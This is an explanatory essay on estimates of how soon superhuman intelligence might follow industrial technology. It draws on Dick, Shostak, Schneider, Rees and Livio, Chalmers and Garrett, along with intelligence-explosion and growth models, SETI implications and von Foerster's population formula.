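# How Soon Superhuman Intelligence Could Follow Industrial Technology

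## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some astronomers, philosophers and computer scientists argue that a civilisation with factories, power grids, radio and its first computers is at most a few centuries away from minds far more capable than its own. Those minds could be machines or improved biological brains. The argument appears most often in writing about extraterrestrial life, because it implies that the oldest minds in the galaxy, if there are any, stopped being biological long ago.

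The philosopher Susan Schneider wrote in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) that, judging by the human case, the shift from biological to "postbiological" minds "may take only a few hundred years". The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that humans have perhaps one or two more centuries before inorganic intelligence overtakes them. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for alien signals, estimated in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* that computers come within fifty years of radio, and AI probably fifty to a hundred years after computers.

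These estimates have different starting points and endpoints. Rees and Livio count from the present, Shostak counts from radio, and Schneider names no starting point. Shostak's schedule ends with the invention of AI, while the others have in mind something that surpasses people. Comparing the estimates requires fixing both points. The starting point here is the industrial base, roughly the technology of the mid-twentieth century: mass industry, electricity, radio and the first electronic computers.

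### The two intervals

The first interval runs from the industrial base to human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can. The second runs from human-level AI to superhuman intelligence, meaning an artificial or biological mind far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A civilisation that improves brains and never builds human-level AI has no equally clear dividing point, so its first interval ends with an equivalent gain in biological intelligence.

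The philosopher David Chalmers made much the same division in *The Singularity* (2010). He put human-level AI "within centuries", then allowed decades for the step to a machine smarter than the smartest human, and decades more for a machine as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He expected each step only in the absence of "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A civilisation that destroys itself in a nuclear war is therefore no counterexample to his argument, though it matters to anyone asking what usually happens.

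An argument about the length of one interval need not apply to the other. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and worked out when computers would catch up. That calculation bears only on the first interval. He expected the second to be short for other reasons, namely that machines would help to design better machines, hardware would keep getting faster, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. If he underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, only the first interval would be longer. If each improvement to a human-level machine turned out to be much harder than the one before, the second interval could last for centuries, however short the first had been.

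Well-known forecasts of human-level AI are easy to confuse with forecasts of superhuman intelligence. Chalmers collected examples of both. The statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Even if Kurzweil is right, superhuman intelligence could still be a long way off.

### Where the bars sit

Authors also disagree about what counts as human level. Chalmers required a machine to be at least as intelligent as an average person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The skilled-human standard is stricter than either. For example, a machine that matched the median person at contract law would be no use to a law firm. A lower standard shortens the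 first interval and lengthens the second by the same amount.

Definitions vary more at the upper end. Bostrom required an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. All of these definitions exclude a program such as AlphaGo, which beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

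Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed, number and quality as ways a mind might be better. A reading guide to it, *Superintelligence 5*, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones. According to the guide, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A mind of higher quality can do things that ordinary minds cannot manage in practice at any speed, just as humans can use language and other animals cannot.

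The length of the second interval depends heavily on which of these one accepts. For example, if a human-level program runs on hardware that doubles in speed every eighteen months, the figure Bostrom used in 1998, it will think a thousand times faster after fifteen years, even if nobody learns anything new about intelligence. Bostrom called the result "weak superintelligence". Chalmers would not count it as superintelligence, because he stipulated that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence.

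Large numbers of minds are even easier to get, because software can be copied perfectly, memories included, and the only limit is the hardware to run the copies. It is less clear whether many minds together count as a superhuman mind. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under his later test, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* records it, a system of many smaller minds qualifies if its overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A large population of human-level machines might pass that test soon after the first one runs. A qualitatively better mind needs further discoveries, and the length of the second interval is most uncertain for this form. Bostrom argues, however, that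 the forms could lead to one another, since fast or numerous minds could do the research that produces better ones.

### Explosion, steady progress and economic growth

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress that occurs because improved minds are better at producing further improvements. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses the term in nearly the same way, for AI progress that speeds up once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. Many writers say "singularity" instead, but that word has several meanings. Chalmers found it used for unpredictable technological change in general, for Good's feedback process, and for a literal point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

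Progress can be extremely fast without any explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation each year for the same result. Multiplying these gives growth of a little over elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute doubles roughly every three and a half months and grows by a factor of ten billion over a decade, but the growth rate is the same in the tenth year as in the first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives another case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI simply made research run ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, with all the dangers of that, but the curve would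 keep its shape.

Acceleration can also occur without feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows by a factor of about 25 a year. Total research effort grows at about the human rate while AI systems do a small share of the work, but at close to the AI rate once their share catches up. Growth in the total therefore rises sharply even if neither rate has increased and no AI system has improved another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this shift to be enough to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years.

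Researchers therefore need to know what caused a measured speed-up before they can call it an explosion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Laboratories had focused their training on those subjects, where a computer can check the answers, and the gain may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Economic growth measures output, which can rise sharply even if the most capable minds get no better. Genewein and colleagues describe such a case, which they call "cognitive industrialization". If the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars now will cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Businesses could then automate a great deal even if no better AI system ever appeared. Conversely, AI could improve rapidly inside a few laboratories before factories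 and power stations had time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat explosive industrial expansion as a step that would follow the intelligence explosion.

### Three kinds of growth

Under exponential growth, the amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there. In symbols, dA/dt = kA, where A is the growing quantity and k a constant. The percentage rate never changes, and neither does the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Here is a computer speed that doubles every two years:

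| Years elapsed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Ord takes a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Carried forward from a starting value of 1, the pattern gives:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
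|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the month | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Size at the end | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 67.0 |

The doublings come closer and closer together. Still, the size is finite at the end of every month, however far one extends the table.

Singular growth is super-exponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years because of the work of chip designers, and that human-level machines take over the designing. Once their speed has doubled they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three:

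| Years elapsed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The waiting times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year four. A smooth curve through these points is 4/(4 − t), with t in years. This curve is a hyperbola, the usual example of singular growth. Early data would not reveal that the growth is singular. After one year the hyperbola has reached only 1.33, while the exponential in the first table has reached 1.41.

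Economists usually model such processes by making dA/dt proportional to some power of A. If the power is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is any higher, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that a rising growth rate need not lead to a singularity, and that the lack of a middle case comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt equals A log A, for instance, A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. When improvement comes in rounds, growth can be singular only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The generation time is the time one round of self-improvement takes, from one system to the better successor it helps to build. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation describes a stretch of the curve, and some limit takes over before the date at which A would become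 infinite.

### Earth's timeline

Earth is the only case anyone can date. The years below mark the first commercial steam engines built to James Watt's improved design, Guglielmo Marconi's early wireless signals, the completion of the American computer ENIAC, and the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

| Starting point | Year | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
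| Steam industry | 1776 | 250 |
| Radio | 1895 | 131 |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | 81 |
| AI as a research field | 1956 | 70 |

Shostak's schedule fits these dates very well. The computer came fifty years after radio, and his further fifty to a hundred years put AI between 1995 and 2045. But the fit doesn't test the schedule, because he could only have got the numbers from Earth.

By late 2026 AI systems had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and had found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system's kernel, among other results that Genewein and colleagues list. People disagree about whether the first interval is over. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president,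 Greg Brockman, said that for him personally it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the Australian specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) were not persuaded. Part of the problem is the term "AGI" itself, which according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, was once used in technical papers and has since shifted in meaning.

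The length of the first interval depends less on this disagreement than on where one starts counting. If "industrial technology" begins with ENIAC, the interval lasted 81 years if Huang and Brockman are right, and will have lasted 115 if human-level AI arrives only in 2060. If it begins with Watt's engine, the figures are 250 and 284 years. Choosing Watt over ENIAC adds 169 years, about five times the 34 years between the two finishing dates.

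## Arguments that the gap is a few centuries or less

All the arguments for a gap of a few centuries extrapolate from Earth's history since about 1900, into the future or to other planets. They differ in their reasons for extrapolating and in whether those reasons support any particular number of years.

### Dick's postbiological universe

The astronomer and historian Steven J. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, asked what the intelligence in the universe would be like if much of it were very old. He concluded that most of it would be artificial. He calls this a "postbiological universe", meaning one where the majority of intelligent life has gone beyond flesh and blood. The argument runs:

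1. The oldest extraterrestrial intelligence could be several billion years old.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably far longer.
3. In the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution, and it would have produced something far beyond biological intelligence.
4. Therefore most intelligence in the universe is postbiological.

There is good astronomical evidence that intelligence could be billions of years old. Dick takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and the oldest Sun-like stars to be about 12.5 billion. If intelligence needs five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first minds could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. For our galaxy, he estimates four to five billion years ago. Other astronomers he cites estimate ages between 1.7 and 8 billion years, and an error of a billion years would not weaken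 the argument.

The lifetime of a civilisation is much harder to estimate. Astronomers call it L, the last term in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which suitable stars form by L and a series of other factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets with life. Dick admits that we are the only data point for L, and that we show only that it is at least 100 years. An asteroid or comet impact big enough to bring down a civilisation might come every 300,000 years. A civilisation that could survive such events might last for billions of years, but this is a hope that no measurement supports.

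The timetable depends on cultural evolution, where Dick has the least basis for prediction. He says that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that even a good one would probably not predict our own future, let alone that of aliens. So he extrapolates current trends and assumes that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, which he calls the Intelligence Principle. For the trends, he relies on forecasts about Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would match and then surpass people within a century. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1994 that a machine as intelligent as a human was "thirty-odd years" away, or between 2024 and 2033.

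From this Dick draws up a table of what a civilisation is like at different lifetimes, and what that means for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

| Lifetime L | Stage | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but near our level, so a radio search could work |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Mixture of machine and biology | Needs a mixture of techniques |
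| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

Dick measures a civilisation's age from when it enters the age of electronic computers, which he treats as almost simultaneous with radio. On Earth the two are fifty years apart. That difference is negligible over billions of years, but it changes which row of his table humanity falls in, because the top row covers only a hundred years. Humanity is 81 years old and still biological if we count from ENIAC, but 131 and should already be a mixture if we count from Marconi. Dick must have counted from radio when he wrote in 2003 that L was at least 100 years.

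The boundaries are round numbers for which Dick gives no calculation, and his prose is less precise than his table. He writes that a postbiological universe is possible if L exceeds "a few hundred or a few thousand years", and that the transition is almost certain past 1,000. His argument therefore allows for a gap of a few centuries, but the figure he would defend is about a thousand years.

### Shostak's schedule and Schneider's short window

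Seth Shostak gave his much-quoted schedule in an interview for Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots*. Spelled out, his reasoning is:

1. Any civilisation whose signals we pick up has invented radio.
2. Within fifty years of radio, a civilisation has computers.
3. Probably fifty to a hundred years after that, it has AI, and biological brains become obsolete.
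4. Civilisations go on using radio for much longer than this.
5. Therefore a signal, if we ever receive one, will probably come from machines.

Shostak suggested that a civilization uses radio for 10,000 years, an estimate he considered conservative. If a signal is equally likely to come from any moment in that span, there is a 1.5 per cent chance that its senders are in their first 150 years of radio use.

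The step from computers to AI is the only part of the schedule that we can still test on Earth. *Electronic E.T.* (Wall, 2016) reports Shostak's dates from a conference talk as about 1900 for radio and 1945 for the computer, so the range for AI is still 1995 to 2045. The early end was clearly wrong, since no machine in 1995 came close to matching a skilled human. If Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman are right that AGI arrived in 2026, it came 81 years after the computer and the schedule holds. If human-level AI comes after 2045, the schedule is wrong for Earth, the only planet it is based on.

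By the time of that talk, Shostak allowed for a longer gap. He told the audience that AI might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250, but that the exact date did not matter because any society that invents radio will invent its successors within a few centuries. Those dates are 155, 205 and 305 years after the invention of the computer. The longest of these gaps is three times the longest he had allowed in the Motherboard interview.

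Some of Earth's schedule may well hold elsewhere. In Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*, Shostak called the path from radio to computers "a hard arc to avoid". Engineering history gives some support for this, since ENIAC computed with vacuum tubes, which manufacturers were already making for radio sets. The step from computers to AI is harder to generalise. Popular Science points out that it began quickly on Earth, with a neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells) running by 1954, eight years after ENIAC went online. But 72 years later specialists still dispute whether anyone has built human-level AI, so the quick start is a poor guide to how long the whole step takes.

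Shostak also estimates the second interval. In The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, an excerpt from a 2023 book by the science writer Jaime Green, he guesses that a computer with one human's cognitive capability would lead within thirty years to one with the capability of all humans combined. If that means an eight-billionfold increase, it takes 33 doublings, one every eleven months. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would need 66 years, so he is assuming faster progress than hardware alone has usually provided.

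Susan Schneider makes a related argument from what she calls the "short window observation". By the time a society can transmit radio signals, she says, it is probably close to upgrading its own biology. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. On Earth, work on AI and on devices that connect brains to computers began within about a century of radio.
2. Other technological societies probably develop in a similar way.
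3. So only a short time separates a society's first radio signals from the upgrading of its own minds.
4. Most other civilisations are far older than ours.
5. Therefore the most advanced civilisations are probably postbiological.

In the Motherboard interview, Schneider cited a neural implant programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, as evidence that humanity's own window is closing. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015), she limited her conclusion to the most advanced civilisations, and to those that had survived their technological maturity. She expected the first alien life anyone finds to be microbial. She also told Popular Science that she worried technological civilisations might not last long.

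Her window ends as soon as a society starts to alter its own minds, whereas Shostak's lasts until it develops AI. An implant that restores a patient's memory is a step towards altering minds, but it doesn't make the patient cleverer than other people. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) goes further and expects advanced civilisations to tend towards superintelligence. Implants are decent evidence that societies start modifying brains soon after they have electronics, but much weaker evidence about how soon the modified brains become superhuman.

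In Nautilus, Schneider also uses "postbiological" for a mind that becomes superintelligent through purely biological improvements, such as enhancing the small columns of neurons in the cortex. Her claim is therefore easier to satisfy than Shostak's, since a civilisation that never builds a thinking machine could still pass through the window.

### Rees and Livio on the limits of brains

Martin Rees and Mario Livio offer a reason that does not depend on any trend. Their case in Scientific American comes down to four steps:

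1. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and humans may already be near the limits.
2. Electronic computers face no such limits.
3. So machines will eventually think far better than organic brains can.
4. On Earth this may take only one or two more centuries.

The limits on brains would apply on any planet whose inhabitants are organic, so this argument generalises better than Shostak's. But it doesn't imply a date, since someone could accept those limits and still expect machines to take ten thousand years to overtake brains. Rees and Livio base their estimate of one or two centuries on the range of opinion among people who study AI, some of whom expect machine dominance within decades and others within centuries. Counted from ENIAC, the estimate is roughly 180 to 280 years. They concede that conjectures about intelligent life elsewhere are far less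 secure than conjectures about simple life.

### Chalmers's three steps

David Chalmers is concerned with Earth alone, and he states his premises more exactly than anyone else in this debate. He writes "AI" for a machine at the level of an average human, "AI+" for one smarter than any human, and "AI++" for the level he defined by comparison with a mouse. Chalmers then argues:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
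2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers the three waits combined, which he treats as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He kept these terms loose so that his conclusion would be more cautious than Good's or Kurzweil's. He himself expected human-level AI earlier than the terms require. In 2010 he thought it more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

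A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build a successor. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be true by definition. If no machine could ever do what a brain does, that would not be a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

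Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and this brain emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. The separate evolution of clever animals such as octopuses is better evidence, because we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever.

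Chalmers offers a rough timetable for emulation. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for any remaining work on the cells' internal structure and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. That puts emulation at 2300, 355 years after ENIAC. Chalmers says these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science", but unlike Rees and Livio's figure, they divide the work into parts, so a neuroscientist can check progress on each.

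The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and a better learning algorithm should produce a better learner. But a more accurate emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Emulation is therefore little help in getting beyond AI, though it gives Chalmers his best reason to expect AI in the first place. He answers that running emulated brains on fast hardware, or experimenting on them, would help people find an extendible method. The problem may not arise in practice, because the leading AI systems of 2026 came out of machine learning, which he counts as extendible.

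To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each built by the one before and more intelligent than its builder by at least some fixed amount. Enough such steps must add up to superintelligence. The series continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and describes how it could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the compounded gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

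Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the gains could shrink in this way. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must improve on its builder by at least the fixed minimum. This answers the logical point, but a definition can't guarantee that machines will be able to build such successors. If they can't, the second interval could be very long.

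The time limits matter too. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that existing trends, such as the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade, would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that this rise would add 90 points in 300 years. People that intelligent might reach AI+, but they would be nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice. He concludes that AI++ will not arrive within centuries without some faster process.

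### Garrett's formula

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, has put the speed of technological change into an equation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, represents a civilisation's technological level by a single number K that grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ e^(αt)

Here K₀ is the level at the start, t is time in years and α is the growth rate. Now pick a lower level Kmin and an upper level Kmax. Solving the equation for t gives the dates at which the civilisation reaches each of them:

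t₁ = ln(Kmin/K₀)/α

t₂ = ln(Kmax/K₀)/α

Subtracting t₁ from t₂ removes K₀ and leaves the time it takes to get from one level to the other:

time = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

The growth rate α equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so the result is just the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each. Garrett assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin. A million is very nearly 2 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the civilisation needs twenty doublings:

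| Doubling time | α per year | Garrett's description | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | Slow, pre-industrial | About 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 0.03 | Moderate, late twentieth century | About 500 years |
| 5 years | 0.14 | Rapid, early AI era | About 100 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 | Post-biological | About 20 years |

Garrett uses the formula to work out how long a civilisation is detectable. Below Kmin its signals are too weak for us to notice, and above Kmax it uses technology that we wouldn't recognise. He puts this window into the Drake equation in place of L. With optimistic values for the other terms, the number of civilisations we could detect is about a hundredth of the window in years, so with a window of 100 to 200 years we could detect only one or two in the galaxy. There could be a great many other long-lived civilisations that we can't detect.

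The algebra applies beyond detection. It gives the time to cross any fixed range of technology, including the range from the industrial base to superhuman intelligence. But that calculation requires knowing how many times more advanced superhuman intelligence is than the industrial base, which nobody knows.

The millionfold range is an assumption even for its original purpose. Garrett's 2025 paper describes it as a reasonable estimate of how far a technology improves before it becomes obsolete, and *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) calls the same figure conservative. Neither paper derives it from data. A large error in the range changes the result only modestly, because the formula uses the range's logarithm. With a doubling time of 25 years, a thousandfold improvement takes about 250 years, and an improvement by a factor of 10^15 takes about 1,250.

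Any error in the doubling time produces a proportional error in the estimated gap. Technology has to double at least every fifteen years to cross a millionfold range in 300 years, so the formula gives "a few centuries" only if one assumes fast growth.

Garrett took his slower doubling times from the "knowledge doubling curve" of the American designer Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and about every 25 years by 1950. These figures are hard to interpret because knowledge has no agreed unit, and neither does Garrett's K. Garrett also labels the 100-year rate "pre-industrial", although Fuller's estimate runs to 1900, more than a century after Watt's engine.

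The faster rates have other problems. Garrett supports the five-year figure by pointing to computer chips, which double in power about every two years, and to AI models, which he says double in capability in about a year or less. He then picks a slower rate for technology as a whole because it seems reasonable. The one-year rate is a supposition about what a civilisation run by superintelligent machines might achieve. It can't be used to estimate how long such a civilisation takes to appear, because it applies only once the machines exist.

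Garrett's one example from Earth is radio. Between about 1930 and 1990, a small number of powerful analogue transmitters dominated our radio emissions, and since then huge numbers of weak digital devices have replaced them. He thinks this agrees with the model, but it fits his chosen numbers badly. The easily detectable period lasted about sixty years, long enough for only a fivefold improvement at his 25-year doubling time for the late twentieth century. Either radio advanced far faster than technology in general, or a technology can become obsolete long before it has improved a millionfold.

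The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but on Fuller's curve the doubling time falls from 100 years to 25. Garrett acknowledges that if the growth rate varies, the answer depends on the whole history of growth, and his equation is then an approximation based on the average rate.

Faster growth can shorten the gap considerably. Suppose a civilisation needs twenty doublings, starts in 1945 with a doubling time of 25 years and switches to five years in 2020. It completes three doublings in the first 75 years and the other seventeen in the next 85, for a total of 160 years. At the slower rate throughout, it would have needed 500. The formula is therefore compatible with a gap of a century or two from the industrial base if growth speeds up, but only the historical record can settle whether it does. Garrett also lists reasons growth might slow, including the cost of replacing old infrastructure,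 limits on energy use and deliberate decisions to stop.

### One planet, and an unfinished case

The main objection to all of these timetables is that they generalise from one planet. Popular Science notes that SETI has a single data point, and Schneider says in Nautilus that the human experience is the only example we have. A single case cannot show how much civilisations vary. If the typical gap were 2,000 years and Earth were unusually quick, our history would look the same.

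Worse, Earth's case is unfinished. If human-level AI has not yet arrived, Earth's record gives only a lower bound of 81 years for the first interval. It provides almost no evidence about the second interval, which would be only a few months old even if Huang and Brockman are right.

Here are the estimates with the clock started in 1945:

| Source | What happens | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Shostak in Motherboard | AI | 50 to 100 |
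| Shostak in Wall | AI, if it comes late | 155 to 305 |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI, more likely than not | Under 155 |
| Rees and Livio in Scientific American | Machines overtake humans | About 180 to 280 |
| Chalmers | Brain emulation, in stages | 355 |
| Dick | Postbiological transition, almost certainly | 1,000 |

The longest estimate is twenty times the shortest. Some of the spread comes from the different endpoints, but even the estimates for human-level AI differ several-fold, although everyone had the same history available. Agreement between estimates adds little support because they were not based on separate evidence.

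Past forecasts also give reason for caution. In an excerpt in The Daily Beast, Green recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a computer with human intelligence within three to eight years, a forecast now almost fifty years overdue. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. An error of fifty years matters much more for a schedule of fifty to a hundred years than for an estimate of several centuries. Green also reports the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf's view that an era of machines is only one path a civilisation might take.

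The best reply is that the exact length of the gap hardly matters, since even thousands of years are short in cosmic time. Shostak made this reply when he dismissed the difference between 2100 and 2250. Rees and Livio make it too, calling both decades and centuries an instant compared with the time evolution took to produce us. Dick calculates that if a civilisation is biological for a thousand years and then lasts a billion, only about one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time. If the gap were ten times longer, the figure would still be only one in a hundred thousand.

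How good the reply is depends on how long civilisations last. Suppose that they arise at a steady rate, that each begins as biological, and that all of them make the transition after the same gap. The share still biological at any moment is then the gap divided by the lifetime:

| Gap | Lifetime 10,000 years | Lifetime 1 million years | Lifetime 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
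| 3,000 years | 30% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

The reply succeeds easily if civilisations last a million years or more. If they last only the 10,000 years that Shostak suggested for radio use, a gap of 3,000 years would leave nearly a third of them biological, and his bet on machines would be much less safe. Making this reply also means giving up the claim that the gap is a few centuries or less. The reply supports the conclusion that the oldest minds are mostly postbiological, which is what astronomers searching for signals care about, but it doesn't show whether Earth will have superhuman intelligence in a hundred years or in three thousand.

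Machines could also predominate without every civilisation making the transition. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran the Drake equation 100,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, once for biological intelligence and once for artificial. He treated building AI as an extra step, as hard as learning to communicate between the stars. Biological civilisations had a median lifetime of 1,000 years and artificial ones a million. Artificial intelligence prevailed in the Milky Way in 48 per cent of runs and biological intelligence in 16 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent had neither.

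When De Visscher gave biological and artificial civilisations the same long lifetimes, artificial intelligence still led by 48 per cent to 29, even though biological civilisations were roughly a hundred times as numerous. This is because he assumed that machines spread faster, and so counted the galaxy as belonging to them whenever it contained at least one artificial civilisation. His equations contain no term for the time between a civilisation's first computers and its first AI, so the percentages would be the same whether that took fifty years or five thousand.

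## Whether growth is steady or speeding up

If a civilisation's economy grows by 3 per cent a year, about the rate of the world economy today, it doubles every 23 years. Ten doublings make it a thousand times larger and take about 235 years. If each doubling takes only 80 per cent as long as the one before, the same ten take about 105 years:

| Doublings completed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
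| Years at a steady 3% | 23 | 47 | 117 | 235 | 469 |
| Years if each doubling takes 80% as long as the last | 23 | 42 | 79 | 105 | 116 |

Garrett's formula requires twenty doublings, which take 469 years at the steady rate and 116 years at the accelerating rate. A timetable of a century or two may therefore depend on whether growth speeds up. Economists and physicists have studied this question using estimates of population and output that go back ten thousand years or more.

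### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, published a formula for world population with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, it matched the estimates for the years 1 to 1958 extremely well:

N(t) = C/(t₀ − t)

N is the number of people, t is the year, C is a constant of about 180 billion, and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They estimated t₀ at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and called that date "doomsday" in the title of their paper. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

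The formula is a hyperbola, like Solomonoff's curve for computer speed. Population doubles each time the years left before t₀ halve, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people alive. Von Foerster's explanation was that people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population does better against nature, whereas creatures that can't communicate mostly compete with one another.

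Population fell far below the formula's predictions years before that date. The formula gives population growth of about 13 per cent a year in 2019 and a population above 50 billion by the middle of 2023. Actual growth was about 1 per cent in 2019, and the population was 8.06 billion in 2023. The gap opened because birth rates fell. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites United Nations figures showing a drop from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Rising output then increased income per person instead of population.

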